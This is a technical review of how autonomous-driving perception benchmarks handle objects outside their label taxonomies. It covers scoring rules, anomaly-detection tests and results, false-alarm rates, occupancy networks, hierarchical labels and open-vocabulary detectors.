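Most detection benchmarks rank systems by mean average precision. For each class, the scoring program sorts the detector's reports by confidence and goes down the list. The precision P(k) is the share of the first k reports that match a labelled object of that class. In its simplest form, average precision is

$$AP_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{matches}} P(k), \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} AP_c$$

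where N_c is the number of labelled objects in class c, and the first sum includes only reports that match one. An object that the detector misses adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N_c, so it lowers the score. The mean covers only the C classes on the benchmark's list, and an object outside them appears in no N_c at all.

Suppose a benchmark scores cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and its test images contain four people on foot and one wheelchair user. Two detectors each score 80 per cent on cars and 60 per cent on cyclists, and both find all four people on foot. Detector A misses the wheelchair user, while Detector B reports that person as a pedestrian, with the third-highest confidence of its five pedestrian reports.

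If the wheelchair user has no scored label, B's third report is a false alarm. Its precision at the four matches is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so its average precision for pedestrians is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8}{4} \approx 88.8\%$$

while A gets 100 per cent. The means depend on how the benchmark treats that one person:

| Treatment of the wheelchair user | Detector A (misses) | Detector B (reports a pedestrian) |
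|---|---|---|
| No label; a report is a false alarm | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| Ignore region; a report has no effect | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Member of the pedestrian class | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Separate wheelchair class | 60.0% | 57.2% |

A car with detector B would probably brake for the wheelchair user, and a car with detector A might not. Yet B scores higher than A only when the benchmark counts wheelchair users as pedestrians. Giving them a separate class makes the gap visible because both scores fall sharply, but B then ranks below A, because its detection counts as both a miss in the wheelchair class and a false alarm in the pedestrian class.

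The nuScenes scoring ignores areas marked as bicycle racks, because annotators did not label each bicycle inside them. The nuScenes supplement describes no such exemption for wheelchairs, so a detector that reported wheelchair users as pedestrians could lose points.

Per-class scoring gives weight to rare objects that are on the list. PointPillars, a lidar detector that the nuScenes team tested, scored 68.4 per cent on cars and 1.1 per cent on bicycles. Bicycles counted as much towards its mean of 30.5 per cent as cars, which are far more numerous. Fong and colleagues defend this design by comparing it with KITTI, which has separate rankings for each class and difficulty level. Most papers that use KITTI report only the results for cars at medium difficulty.

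Another measure, planning KL-divergence, is more closely tied to driving. It compares the plan a planner makes from the detector's output with the plan it makes from human-labelled boxes. A harmless confusion between categories should therefore barely affect the score. But if the human-labelled boxes leave out a wheelchair user, the reference plan also drives through the space that person occupies, and the measure doesn't penalize the detector for missing them.

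### Merging lists that disagree

Datasets are hard to combine into one longer list of objects because their definitions don't match. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of mismatch. One dataset may label something that another ignores, such as traffic cones, which nuScenes labels and SemanticKITTI does not. One may use broader categories than another, as Waymo does by putting cars, trucks and buses in a single vehicle class. Two datasets may also use the same word for different things. For example, nuScenes and SemanticKITTI differ on whether a bicycle lane is part of the road or the sidewalk.

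*MSeg* (Lambert et al., 2020) combined datasets of everyday, indoor and driving scenes under one list of 194 categories. Pooling the original labels gave poor results, so annotators relabelled more than 220,000 objects in over 80,000 images, partly to separate cyclists from pedestrians in datasets that had called both "person". This took more than 1.34 years of combined working time. Where a distinction was not worth the relabelling, the team merged the finer classes into broader ones.

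Zendel and colleagues (2022) wrote a common labelling policy for four driving datasets in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They added "pickup" and "van" as new classes to clear up confusion between existing vehicle labels, and published the corrections needed for older datasets. Merging these datasets added detail only because people went back to the images.

A merged list also can't contain a category that none of its sources labelled. If only some sources labelled it, the combined labels can be inconsistent. For example, if a team adds the nuScenes wheelchair class to Waymo's data without relabelling, the detector learns to label a wheelchair user "wheelchair" from the nuScenes images and probably "pedestrian" from the Waymo images.

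A common standard could prevent some of this. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, set up the OpenLABEL project because organisations describe the same road objects in different ways. Its proposal for the standard calls the lack of one a "significant safety threat". That seems too strong, because a company can build a safe car with private definitions if its own software uses them consistently. The danger is greater when the company buys labelled data or tests its software against a list that defines objects differently.

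OpenLABEL also leaves the question of what to label to a sister project, OpenXOntology. It specifies only how to write labels down, so two companies could both follow the format and still disagree about who counts as a pedestrian. Its most useful feature for composite objects is that annotators can record relations between objects, for example between a pedestrian and a bicycle.

### Who ends up in the residual class

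Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems such as the international list of diseases. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), they argue that such systems always leave some people without a specific category. These people become hard to see because the system records nothing specific about them. That leaves little evidence that they need a category, and the system's designers rarely suffer the consequences.

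The nuScenes team dropped wheelchairs from the classes its benchmark scores because it had few examples. Without a score to improve, researchers have less reason to work on detecting wheelchairs or to collect more examples. But the labels are still available in the dataset, and other researchers have used its uncommon classes to build tests of unknown-object detection.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, tested machine-learning models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. Her essay *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better* (2018) describes how the models responded to a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. All of them would have run her over. The developers said the models were immature and would learn from more data about people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus tested the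 models again after they had been given more data, they still would have run her friend over, and with greater confidence.

She presumes the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and so predicted that her friend would go the other way. If so, "wheelchair" was the right label, but the models associated the wrong direction of travel with it. A forecast based on her friend's measured movement would have done better, as it would have in Tempe. The essay doesn't name the developer or include any logs, so nobody can rule out other causes, such as poor detection of an unusual posture. It is one person's account of a test, but it shows how adding a category could fail to help the people least typical of it.

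### Public lists and the lists inside cars

Companies' internal taxonomies are unpublished and larger than those of the public datasets. Waymo's public dataset labels the box around a school bus only as "vehicle". The software in Waymo's cars has a category for school buses with active signals and a damage score for objects such as poles, and the public dataset has neither. A category missing from a public dataset is therefore weak evidence that the company's cars lack it.

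The public datasets are better evidence about research, because academic groups train and compare their detectors on them. Fong and colleagues, who include people at the company behind nuScenes, report that later datasets adopted many of its conventions. If a benchmark does not score wheelchairs or debris, a high rank on it is not evidence that a method can detect them. A company that adopts the method has to test that itself, using its own labels.

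## Experiments on detecting objects outside the training categories

Researchers have built separate tests for objects that the standard driving benchmarks leave out. They train software on a fixed set of categories, show it an object outside that set, and measure whether it marks the object as unknown. Scores are now very good on camera images but lower on lidar data. In most of these tests, someone chooses the unknown objects in advance, which limits what a good score can prove.

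### Where the unknown objects come from

One way to test detection is to put an unusual object on a road and drive towards it. *Lost and Found* (2016) did this around Stuttgart with 42 types of object. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) did the same for lidar. Two spotters watched the ends of a quiet road while a third person set out objects such as chairs and a computer monitor, and a fourth drove the recording car at up to 50 km/h. The team first checked the leftover objects in its training data and the debris in nuScenes, and avoided anything it found there. Software trained on data containing unlabelled bins, for example, may learn to react to bins, so a bin would no longer be a fair test.

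*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has two parts. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, one contains web photographs with elephants, pianos and tents on or near roads, and the other shows objects that the organisers placed on roads in Germany and Switzerland. They publish labels only for small validation sets, which makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the test.

A cheaper method is to paste objects into existing scenes. *Fishyscapes* (2019) overlays Cityscapes images with objects such as sofas, sheep and aeroplanes, and also reuses Lost and Found images with better labels. Pasting gives exact labels for every pixel, but a pasted sofa may stand out because its lighting and texture don't match the street. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that software trained on pasted objects learns to detect odd textures. It then has trouble detecting a traffic cone standing in the lane,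 because cones are an ordinary sight at the roadside. Their own training images show objects from Cityscapes scenes moved onto the road.

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) tests software on real lidar scans with computer models of objects inserted into them. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) argue that such insertions cannot fully reproduce how real materials reflect a laser or how objects hide one another.

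In the remaining design, researchers remove one or more known classes from the training images of an ordinary dataset and treat them as unknown in the test, so they need no unusual objects. BDD-Anomaly holds out motorcycles, bicycles and trains. Vistas-NP, with 11,167 test images, holds out every class of human. Its designers removed a whole group of classes because a single held-out class can look much like one that stays in the training data, as a train looks like a bus.

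### How software scores unfamiliarity

Most methods give each pixel, lidar point or box a score S, which should be higher for less familiar things. The software marks anything above a chosen threshold as unknown. The simplest score uses the probabilities that the classifier already produces:

$$S_{\text{prob}} = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

The ostrich from the earlier example scores only 0.156, so the software would probably still accept it as a pedestrian.

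The energy score goes back a step, to the raw class scores z:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

For the ostrich's raw scores of 1, 4 and 2, the exponentials add up to 64.7 and the energy score is −4.17. If every raw score were 10 lower, the energy score would rise to 5.83. The energy score therefore reflects the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. This helps only if the network gives unfamiliar objects low raw scores in every class. Ordinary training does not require this, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

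Training with outlier examples supplies that requirement. The developer shows the network some things that belong to no known class and adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log(1 - \sigma(S + b))\big] + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log \sigma(S + b)\big]$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the network learns the offset b. The first penalty grows when a known object gets a high unfamiliarity score, and the second grows when an outlier gets a low one.

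The choice of outliers makes a large difference. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several sources of outliers on the STU validation data, using average precision for the single class "unknown". One obvious source is the points in the training data that belong to no scored class. With only these as outliers, average precision was 2.1 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the network memorising the few repetitive things these points come from, such as bins, parking meters and lamps.

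They then made artificial outliers. Their program picks a patch of road in a lidar scan, raises some of its points in a smooth random pattern, and labels the largest resulting lump as unknown. Training on these lumps alone gave 67.1 per cent, much better than training on real leftover objects, although the lumps resemble nothing in particular. Adding the residual points, with a softer target to reflect doubt about them, raised the score to 74.2 per cent.

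### Finding a box before naming it

An object detector may also fail to draw any box around an unknown object. Bunel, Guériau and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception*, explain why this can happen in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies them. Its training rewards a proposal only for matching a labelled object. If a dog in a training image has no label, it counts as background and the detector learns to suppress it.

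Class-agnostic proposals are boxes that the detector suggests without regard to class. To get them, Bunel and colleagues train the proposal stage to estimate how well a box A fits an object's true box B, measured by their overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The network learns this from labelled objects, but an estimate of fit can carry over to other objects more easily than a yes-or-no decision about known classes. The software then goes through the boxes that the classifier assigned to the background and considers those with an estimated overlap above 0.5. It also requires the object to be on ground where something could drive or walk:

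$$S_{\text{road}} = \frac{\text{drivable pixels just below the box}}{\text{all pixels just below the box}}$$

Boxes that also score above 0.4 on this test are labeled "unknown". A ball on the road should pass, but not the same ball on a balcony.

Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, a project from Bosch and Kiel University, use a more forgiving measure. They train their detector to estimate what share of a predicted box B is covered by labelled objects of any kind, G₁ to Gₙ:

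$$S_{\text{cover}} = \frac{|B \cap (G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_n)|}{|B|}$$

Suppose a predicted box contains two cars side by side, one filling 40 per cent of it and the other 30 per cent. Its best overlap with a single car is 0.4, but its coverage is 0.7. Coverage suits unknown objects because a detector seldom fits a box neatly around a kind of object missing from its training data. UNCOVER also learns an "unknown" class from collections of everyday photographs.

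In *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wong and colleagues at Uber developed a method for detecting unknown objects in lidar data. Their network computes features for each point and a typical set of features, or prototype, for each known object. The software then assigns points to the nearest suitable prototype and clusters the remaining points into unknown objects. They report better results than competing methods on two large driving datasets.

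Nekrasov and colleagues are sceptical of this approach. It did poorly on odd objects in later camera tests, which they blame on its reliance on unlabelled objects in the training data. Even a perfect version would not have been enough in Tempe, where the software labelled Elaine Herzberg "other" several times and then assumed she would stay still.

### What the scores measure

The usual safety measure in these tests is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall, or FPR95. Testers lower the threshold until the software flags 95 per cent of the unknown pixels or points. FPR95 is the share of known pixels or points that the software also flags at that threshold. A lower figure is better, but how low it needs to be depends on the number of known pixels or points.

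*ReinSeg* (2026) counts 87,499 unknown points among the 193,879,969 in the STU validation set, or about one in 2,200. The best version of Li and colleagues' method has an FPR95 of 1.43 per cent on this set. At the corresponding threshold, an average scan would contain about 42 correctly flagged points and 1,400 false ones, so only 3 per cent of the flagged points would be real unknowns.

Average precision falls when false alarms rank above real unknowns, so it makes a method look worse than FPR95 does when unknowns are rare. A method that scored points at random would have an average precision of about 0.05 per cent on these data.

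Both measures count points, whereas a car has to respond to objects. On the separate STU test set, Li and colleagues' method reaches an average precision of 61.3 per cent and an FPR95 of 3.3 per cent. But it finds only 26 per cent of the unknown objects when an object counts as found only if the method outlines it with an overlap of at least half. Its other published scores imply about three false objects for every two correct ones. The overlap requirement is harsh, because a car does not need a perfect outline to stop, but a score for objects is closer to what a planner receives than a score for individual points.

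### Camera results

Mu and colleagues compared published methods in July 2026. The table shows the oldest result in their comparison and the best ones, in per cent.

| Test | Oldest method: average precision | Oldest method: FPR95 | Highest average precision | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 36.6 (2021) | 14.5 | 93.6 | 0.54 |
| Fishyscapes Static (pasted objects) | 48.7 (2021) | 16.8 | 98.0 | 0.04 |
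| SegmentMeIfYouCan, web photographs | 49.1 (2022) | 40.8 | 96.6 | 1.98 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | 5.0 (2022) | 12.7 | 95.3 | 0.05 |

Scores have improved, but no single method produced all the results in the right-hand columns. PixOOD, a 2026 method, has the best scores on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but on the web photographs its average precision drops to 68.9 per cent and its FPR95 is 54.3 per cent. Mu and colleagues' method leads on the web photographs, but its FPR95 on Lost and Found is 11.6 per cent, which they attribute to the very small, isolated objects in that test. A developer who relied on only one of these tests could pick a method that does badly on the unknown objects in the other.

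UNCOVER's results vary even more with the choice of objects. Its measure is recall among the detector's 100 highest-ranked unknown boxes. In the version that learned "unknown" from LVIS, a photograph collection with many classes, it found:

- 94 per cent of the objects in the SegmentMeIfYouCan web photographs
- 78 per cent of the obstacles in the other SegmentMeIfYouCan set
- 59 per cent of the Fishyscapes Lost and Found objects
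- 39 per cent of the traffic signs and lights in BDD100K, an American driving dataset, whose labels the team had withheld
- 16 per cent of the trailers, caravans and "dynamic" objects in Cityscapes, such as bins, prams, wheelchairs and animals

Every result reported for the web photographs is a multiple of 6.25 per cent, which suggests that the top figure is based on only 16 objects. The bottom figure is the most relevant to gaps in a real taxonomy, because it covers things found on ordinary streets that the Cityscapes benchmark ignores. Schmarje and colleagues explain that many of these are small or partly hidden in the background, so some would not matter to a car. Still, the method did worst on the unknown objects that nobody had staged or chosen for being conspicuous.

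UNCOVER's main advantage is speed. It processes 26 images a second, against about 3 for the two pixel-based methods the team tested. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 0.8 metres between images at the higher rate and more than 6 metres at the lower rate.

*COOOL* (2024), short for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label", contains 200 dashcam videos in which drivers met unusual hazards, such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. The videos also show ordinary cars and pedestrians. Students supervised by researchers labelled the objects in every frame. The videos are for testing only. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the three tasks: detecting when the driver reacts, identifying the hazard and describing it. A second workshop, *2COOOL* (2025), continued the project.

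The driver's reaction gives some evidence, independent of any list of categories, that an object mattered. The evidence is imperfect because drivers miss hazards and brake for harmless bags. The organisers also selected the videos, so the challenge can't measure how often such hazards occur.

### Lidar results

Methods that detect unknown objects in images did badly when Nekrasov and colleagues first tried them on lidar scans. The best of the five methods had an average precision of 5.2 per cent on the STU test set and an FPR95 of 58. In one example, the network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high confidence. Unknown objects typically returned fewer than 50 points in a scan of about 100,000, so the scans showed little of their shape.

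Li and colleagues raised the average precision to 61.3 per cent within a year. Part of the gain came from correcting for class imbalance. Roads and buildings supply most lidar points and bicycles very few, so a network can assign low confidence to a bicycle merely because its training data contained few of them. Their software learns the usual pattern of scores for each class and adjusts the unfamiliarity score accordingly. Without this correction, average precision on the validation set fell from 74.2 to 58.7 per cent.

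It is unclear how far the gain carries over to other roads. STU contains only clear daytime scenes. Yan and colleagues also recorded scenes in snow, rain and darkness, with unknown objects such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts, but they did not test Li and colleagues' method. The lowest FPR95 among the methods they tested was 32.7 per cent. The highest average precision was 12.6, from a method with an FPR95 of 100 per cent, which means it would have had to flag every known point as unknown to catch 95 per cent of the unknown points.

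Flagging unknowns also worsened recognition of the known classes. For the best method, the average overlap between predicted and true labels for these classes fell from 41 per cent to 23 per cent when the unknown label was switched on, at a threshold meant to catch 95 per cent of unknown points. The score fell because the software relabelled many correctly recognised points as unknown. Adding cameras improved recognition of known classes in familiar kinds of scene but did not consistently help with unknowns.

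### From false alarms to needless braking

These benchmarks consist largely of scenes that contain an unknown object. In normal driving, almost no frames have one in the car's path, so most alarms from even a very good detector are false.

Suppose a car processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. A dangerous unknown object appears ahead once in 50 hours of driving and stays in view for 3 seconds. The detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of the frames that contain the object and in 0.1 per cent of the others. Over 50 hours:

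| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown object ahead | 30 | 28.5 |
| No unknown object ahead | 1,799,970 | 1,800 |

If π is the share of frames with an unknown object, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{28.5}{28.5 + 1800} \approx 1.6\%$$

If the car braked at every alarm and each false alarm occurred separately, it would brake needlessly 36 times an hour, or 1,800 times for each real object. Reducing this to once in 100 hours would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.6 million frames.

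The car could brake only after three alarms in a row. This would reduce needless braking but not eliminate it, because a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame will often trigger another in the next. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion. If each instead has a 50 per cent chance of recurring in the following frame, the 36 false alarms an hour form about 18 separate runs. A quarter of those last three frames or more, causing about 4.5 needless brakings an hour. Waiting for two more frames also delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. Uber's system in Tempe handled the same problem more crudely, by suppressing braking for one second.

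A second source of evidence can help more if it fails in different situations from the first. Schmarje and colleagues check each detection against a depth map, because road markings and shadows are flat while real objects stick up. On average across several detectors and two datasets, this cut the false-positive rate by 18.4 per cent and slightly raised recall. A cut of that size would reduce the 36 needless brakings to about 29, which is still far too many.

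Researchers disagree about which error matters more. Bunel and colleagues prioritize precision because false detections disrupt driving decisions. Schmarje and colleagues prioritize recall, but warn that false alarms can be just as dangerous when they trigger an emergency brake. They add that overlooking an unknown object is more serious than mistaking it for a known road user, since the car may still make a similar plan after a misclassification. The right balance between precision and recall depends on how the car responds to a detection. A car that only eases off the accelerator can tolerate many more false alarms than one that brakes hard, and easing off may be enough at an early stage.

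### Who chooses the unknowns

The main objection to these tests is that the testers had already thought of the "unknown" objects, including the office chair, the surfboard and the elephant. A company that can list such objects can add them to its taxonomy or training data, or at least write a rule for them. The missed objects that cause crashes are more likely to be ones that nobody at the company listed. A detector that finds 95 per cent of a chosen set therefore does not have a 95 per cent chance of finding the next unfamiliar object on the road.

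The earlier crashes and recalls support this objection. A pickup towed at an angle, a bus in two sections, a person beneath a car and a lane closed by cones would be unusual choices for an anomaly benchmark. Most combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, so a detector could recognise every part and report nothing unknown. Nekrasov and colleagues explicitly exclude vehicle collisions and unexpected driver behaviour, and they present their benchmark only as a test for missing object categories.

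Using software to find candidate objects can reduce the tester's influence. For part of CODA, a 2022 collection of unusual driving scenes, researchers looked for clusters of lidar points that an object detector could not classify, and people then reviewed the candidates. This method can find objects that no one had thought to stage, but it still misses anything the detector classifies confidently and wrongly, like the chair in STU. Nekrasov and colleagues also criticize CODA because some of its objects, such as cones and barriers, may appear in the training data.

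Held-out-class experiments are better than tests that require researchers to imagine what an unknown object would look like and where it would be. Researchers withhold a label such as "vehicle" from training, as if the design team had forgotten that category. The recordings already contain thousands of vehicles in ordinary places, some half hidden behind others. Because the original labels still exist, testers can count every vehicle the system misses.

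Najibi, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, ran this experiment at Waymo. They divided the road users in the Waymo Open Dataset into two groups, vehicles and people (pedestrians and cyclists), and withheld the human labels for one group at a time. To replace them, they generated labels automatically from motion:

1. Software removes the ground from the lidar scans and estimates how each remaining point moves from one scan to the next.
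2. It discards stationary points and groups the others if they are close together and moving alike.
3. It links the groups over time and combines the partial views of each object into a full-sized box.
4. A detector trains on these boxes together with the human labels for the other group.

The results are average precision in per cent, before and after the team added the automatic labels:

| Labels withheld | Withheld group | Other group | Mean of the two |
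|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0 → 65.4 | 88.7 | 44.4 → 77.1 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 0 → 20.8 | 97.5 | 48.8 → 59.2 |

For the experiment without vehicle labels, the paper's text gives a rise in the mean from 48.8 to 77.1 per cent. The first figure should be 44.4, since the paper's table lists 48.8 for the experiment without pedestrian and cyclist labels. The mean is also a poor summary, because half of it comes from the group that kept its human labels. For the group whose labels were withheld, the detector went from finding nothing to a useful result for vehicles and a weak one for people. With human labels, it scored 97.5 per cent for vehicles and 88.7 for people.

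A detector trained only on people found no vehicles, although vehicles are large, common and easy to see in the lidar data. Leaving a category out of the training labels can therefore make a detector miss a whole class of objects that its sensors record clearly. The same automatic labels also improved forecasts of where road users whose labels had been withheld would go.

This only partly answers the objection. The team counted only objects moving faster than 1 metre per second, so the method does not help with a mattress lying in the road or a wheelchair user waiting at the kerb. The training recordings also contained many vehicles, which lacked only human labels. This setup represents reasonably well a category that designers left out even though their cars pass examples every day. Objects the fleet has hardly ever recorded would provide few moving clusters to learn from, so the setup represents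 them poorly.

The gap between 65.4 and 20.8 per cent also shows how much the result depends on which class the researchers withhold. They could leave out each class in turn and report the whole range, which would prevent anyone from choosing a flattering example but would still test only classes that somebody had already thought to label.

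## Experiments with perception that relies less on fixed categories

Open-set detectors keep a fixed list of categories and add a way to flag objects outside it. Some researchers and companies instead try to make the car depend less on the list. Their designs record which space is occupied, fall back on broader labels, match images to words, or plan a path directly from sensor data. Each would help with some of the gaps behind the earlier crashes, but all four still use categories, usually where the car has to choose a response.

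### Marking space as filled

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores, for each one, the probability p that something fills it. Software usually stores this as log-odds, because combining a new reading with the old ones then takes only addition:

$$\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{old}} + \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \ell_0$$

Here q is the probability that the cell is filled, judging by the latest reading alone, and ℓ₀ is the log-odds before any readings. Suppose a cell starts at 50 per cent, so that ℓ₀ is 0, and each lidar reflection from it gives q = 0.7. Each reflection then adds 0.85 to the log-odds, and three bring them to 2.54, or 93 per cent. If the next beam passes straight through and gives q = 0.4, the log-odds fall by 0.41 and the probability drops to 89 per cent. The calculation doesn't use the object's category, so the same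 readings give the same result for a pedestrian or a mattress.

A simple grid handles moving objects poorly because its update rule assumes that a cell's state never changes. When a pedestrian steps out of a cell with a 93 per cent probability of being occupied, the software needs seven readings showing the cell empty to bring that probability below 50 per cent, which takes 0.7 seconds at ten scans a second. The grid also doesn't link the cell she left to the one she entered, so it doesn't provide her speed.

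Neural networks can estimate from camera images which parts of a space are occupied. This approach takes its name and basic idea from *Occupancy Networks* (2019), a method for representing 3D shapes. The network takes a location and returns the probability that the location is occupied, without needing a template for each class of object.

In June 2022, Tesla publicly argued for using such networks in cars. *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (Elluswamy, 2022) describes a network that takes images from eight cameras and, within 10 milliseconds, estimates whether something fills each small block of space around the car. For each 3D location, the network looks up the relevant features in all the images at once, so it produces a single map and engineers don't have to stitch eight together.

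Tesla first meant its occupancy network only for things like walls and trees, because a separate moving-object network already handled vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. In testing, Tesla then found a pickup truck that looked like a fence. On the highway, the moving-object network identified the pickup as a truck, but after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the network no longer counted it as a moving object, so both networks could have missed it. Elluswamy also mentioned mannequins that look like people and a crouching person who could pass for a pile of rubbish from a distance, and called sorting such cases "an impossible fight". Tesla put everything, moving or not, into the occupancy network.

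That network also estimates occupancy flow, the speed and direction in which filled space is moving, by comparing several moments. This is the most useful part for a crash like the one in Tempe, because a woman pushing a bicycle at 1.5 metres per second would appear as filled space moving sideways at that speed, and a change of label would not erase the motion. The evidence in the talk was a set of selected clips, with no rates for missed objects or false alarms. Tesla also kept categories, since Elluswamy said that the occupancy data can carry "semantic classes" to help with control.

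In *Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self Driving*, Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2023) at Waabi, another self-driving company, give a different reason to avoid object lists. A detector has to keep its list short to save computing time, so it leaves out some real objects. An occupancy map can keep weak evidence that a detector would discard. But a dense map of the whole scene takes a lot of computation, and the car's planning software may never need most of it.

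Recent results suggest that finding filled space is much easier than naming what fills it. *LegoOcc++* (2026) tests a system that does both. On a benchmark of indoor rooms, the system's overlap with the true filled space was 59.5 per cent, higher than every method in the comparison that used a fixed list of classes. Its average overlap across named classes was only 21.05 per cent. Part of the difference arises because this average gives a small, rare class as much weight as walls and floors. Rooms are also much smaller than streets, so the 59.5 per cent is weak evidence of how well the system would detect an object 60 metres ahead.

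### Falling back on a broader label

A hierarchical classifier arranges its labels in a tree and stops at a broader label when none of the finer ones is probable enough. Suppose a classifier that wasn't trained on tractors is shown one and produces these probabilities: car 38 per cent, truck 31, bus 24, pedestrian 4 and cyclist 3. A rule that rejects anything below 60 per cent would reject all five labels. But car, truck and bus add up to 93 per cent, so the classifier can report "vehicle". Similarly, it could report "living being" for an animal that might be a horse or a cow.

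Zhou, Wandelburg and Beyerer (2023) built a tree of this kind into a detector in *Unknown-Aware Hierarchical Object Detection in the Context of Automated Driving*. One module locates objects and another classifies them within the tree, and the training data need not include unknown objects. But the fallback helps only when the network is unsure, so the ostrich that scored 84 per cent as a pedestrian would still be classified as one.

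Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, measured how often a broader label is right. Their detector reduces the score y of a specific class c when the score of its parent class is low:

$$\tilde{y}_c = y_c \cdot (y_{\text{parent}})^{\alpha_c}$$

For each class, the network learns a separate strength α, which sets how much the class's label depends on its broader category. A sparrow looks much like other birds, so its label should depend heavily on "bird", while a penguin's should depend on it less. The detector learns only that anything unlabelled is none of the specific known classes, not that it is background, so it could still be some kind of animal or vehicle.

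The tests used everyday photographs, not road scenes. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Test | Unknown objects found | Right parent label, among those found | Found and given the right parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes spread evenly between training and test | 20.9% | 29.9% | 6.2% |
| Similar classes grouped, so some parents are missing from training | 22.6% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| About 1,200 classes, tree of depth 3 | 26.8% | 79.5% | 21.3% |
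| About 1,200 classes, tree of depth 5 | 26.3% | 38.1% | 10.0% |

The detector missed about three-quarters or more of the unknown objects in every test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards known classes, since the network learns what an object looks like from those classes. The second row is the most relevant to a gap in a taxonomy. If the training classes include no animals, the network cannot learn the category "animal", and its choice of parent category for an animal becomes arbitrary. Waymo's public dataset has no animal class for its boxes, so a hierarchy trained on those boxes alone would have the same problem with a deer.

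*Hyp2Former* (Lu, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the category tree into the network's internal representation. It uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can represent a branching tree with little distortion. The network then places an unfamiliar animal closer to "animal" than to "electronics", even if it can't name the species.

A broader label is often more reliable, but it may not give a car enough information to drive. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) found that detectors mostly confuse rare classes with the most common class in the same group. For example, they most often mistake trucks, construction vehicles and emergency vehicles for cars. Reporting "vehicle" would avoid these errors, but the car could then no longer identify an ambulance, which drivers must make way for by law. Mori and colleagues kept only two cautious substitutes among their legal categories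 and ruled out two others because they could lead the car to drive at the wrong speed.

Someone also has to decide which categories belong in the tree. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-set object detection* that tests of unknown objects lack a clear definition of "unknown object", and they use a hierarchy to define the term for their own road benchmark. This makes results easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the categories at a higher level of the hierarchy.

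### Matching images to words

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed list with text. Its designers train two networks on large numbers of images with captions, one for pictures and one for words, so that an image and a matching description produce similar lists of numbers. To label a region of an image, the detector compares its numbers v with the numbers t for each phrase k:

$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\|v\| \, \|t_k\|}$$

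Suppose the ostrich scores 0.22 for "pedestrian" and 0.17 for "bicycle". An engineer can add the word "ostrich" without collecting new pictures, and if the bird scores 0.31 for that word, the detector will choose it. If nobody adds the word, the detector will still choose "pedestrian". The list is much easier to extend this way, but as Zhang and colleagues note, someone still has to supply the phrases.

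Later steps can also reintroduce categories. *OpenBox* (2025) describes a method that automatically produces 3D boxes for many kinds of objects and relies on typical sizes for each category. If such software misclassified a child's ride-on toy as a car, it could draw a box several metres long.

Vision-language models generate their own words, so they don't need a list of phrases, but developers often give them one anyway. For the driving dataset in *AnchorReasoning* (2026), one of these models sorted vehicles into seven types: car, truck, bus, school bus, emergency vehicle, construction vehicle and "other". Many public datasets have no separate category for school buses. The model agreed with human labels on 3,681 of 3,720 vehicles, or 98.95 per cent. However, it chose from a short list of familiar types, and other software had already found the vehicles, so the result doesn't show whether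 the model can find and name an odd object on the road.

The Waymo dataset *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It tests perception only indirectly, because it scores how a model drives instead of how it names objects. It contains 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving, such as animals, furniture or a fire by the road. Scores that depend on labelled boxes work poorly in such scenes. One clip, for example, shows a flock of birds, for which nobody can sensibly draw a box and forecast a path. People therefore rated three possible paths for each clip from 0 to 10, and a model scores well if its path stays close to a highly rated one.

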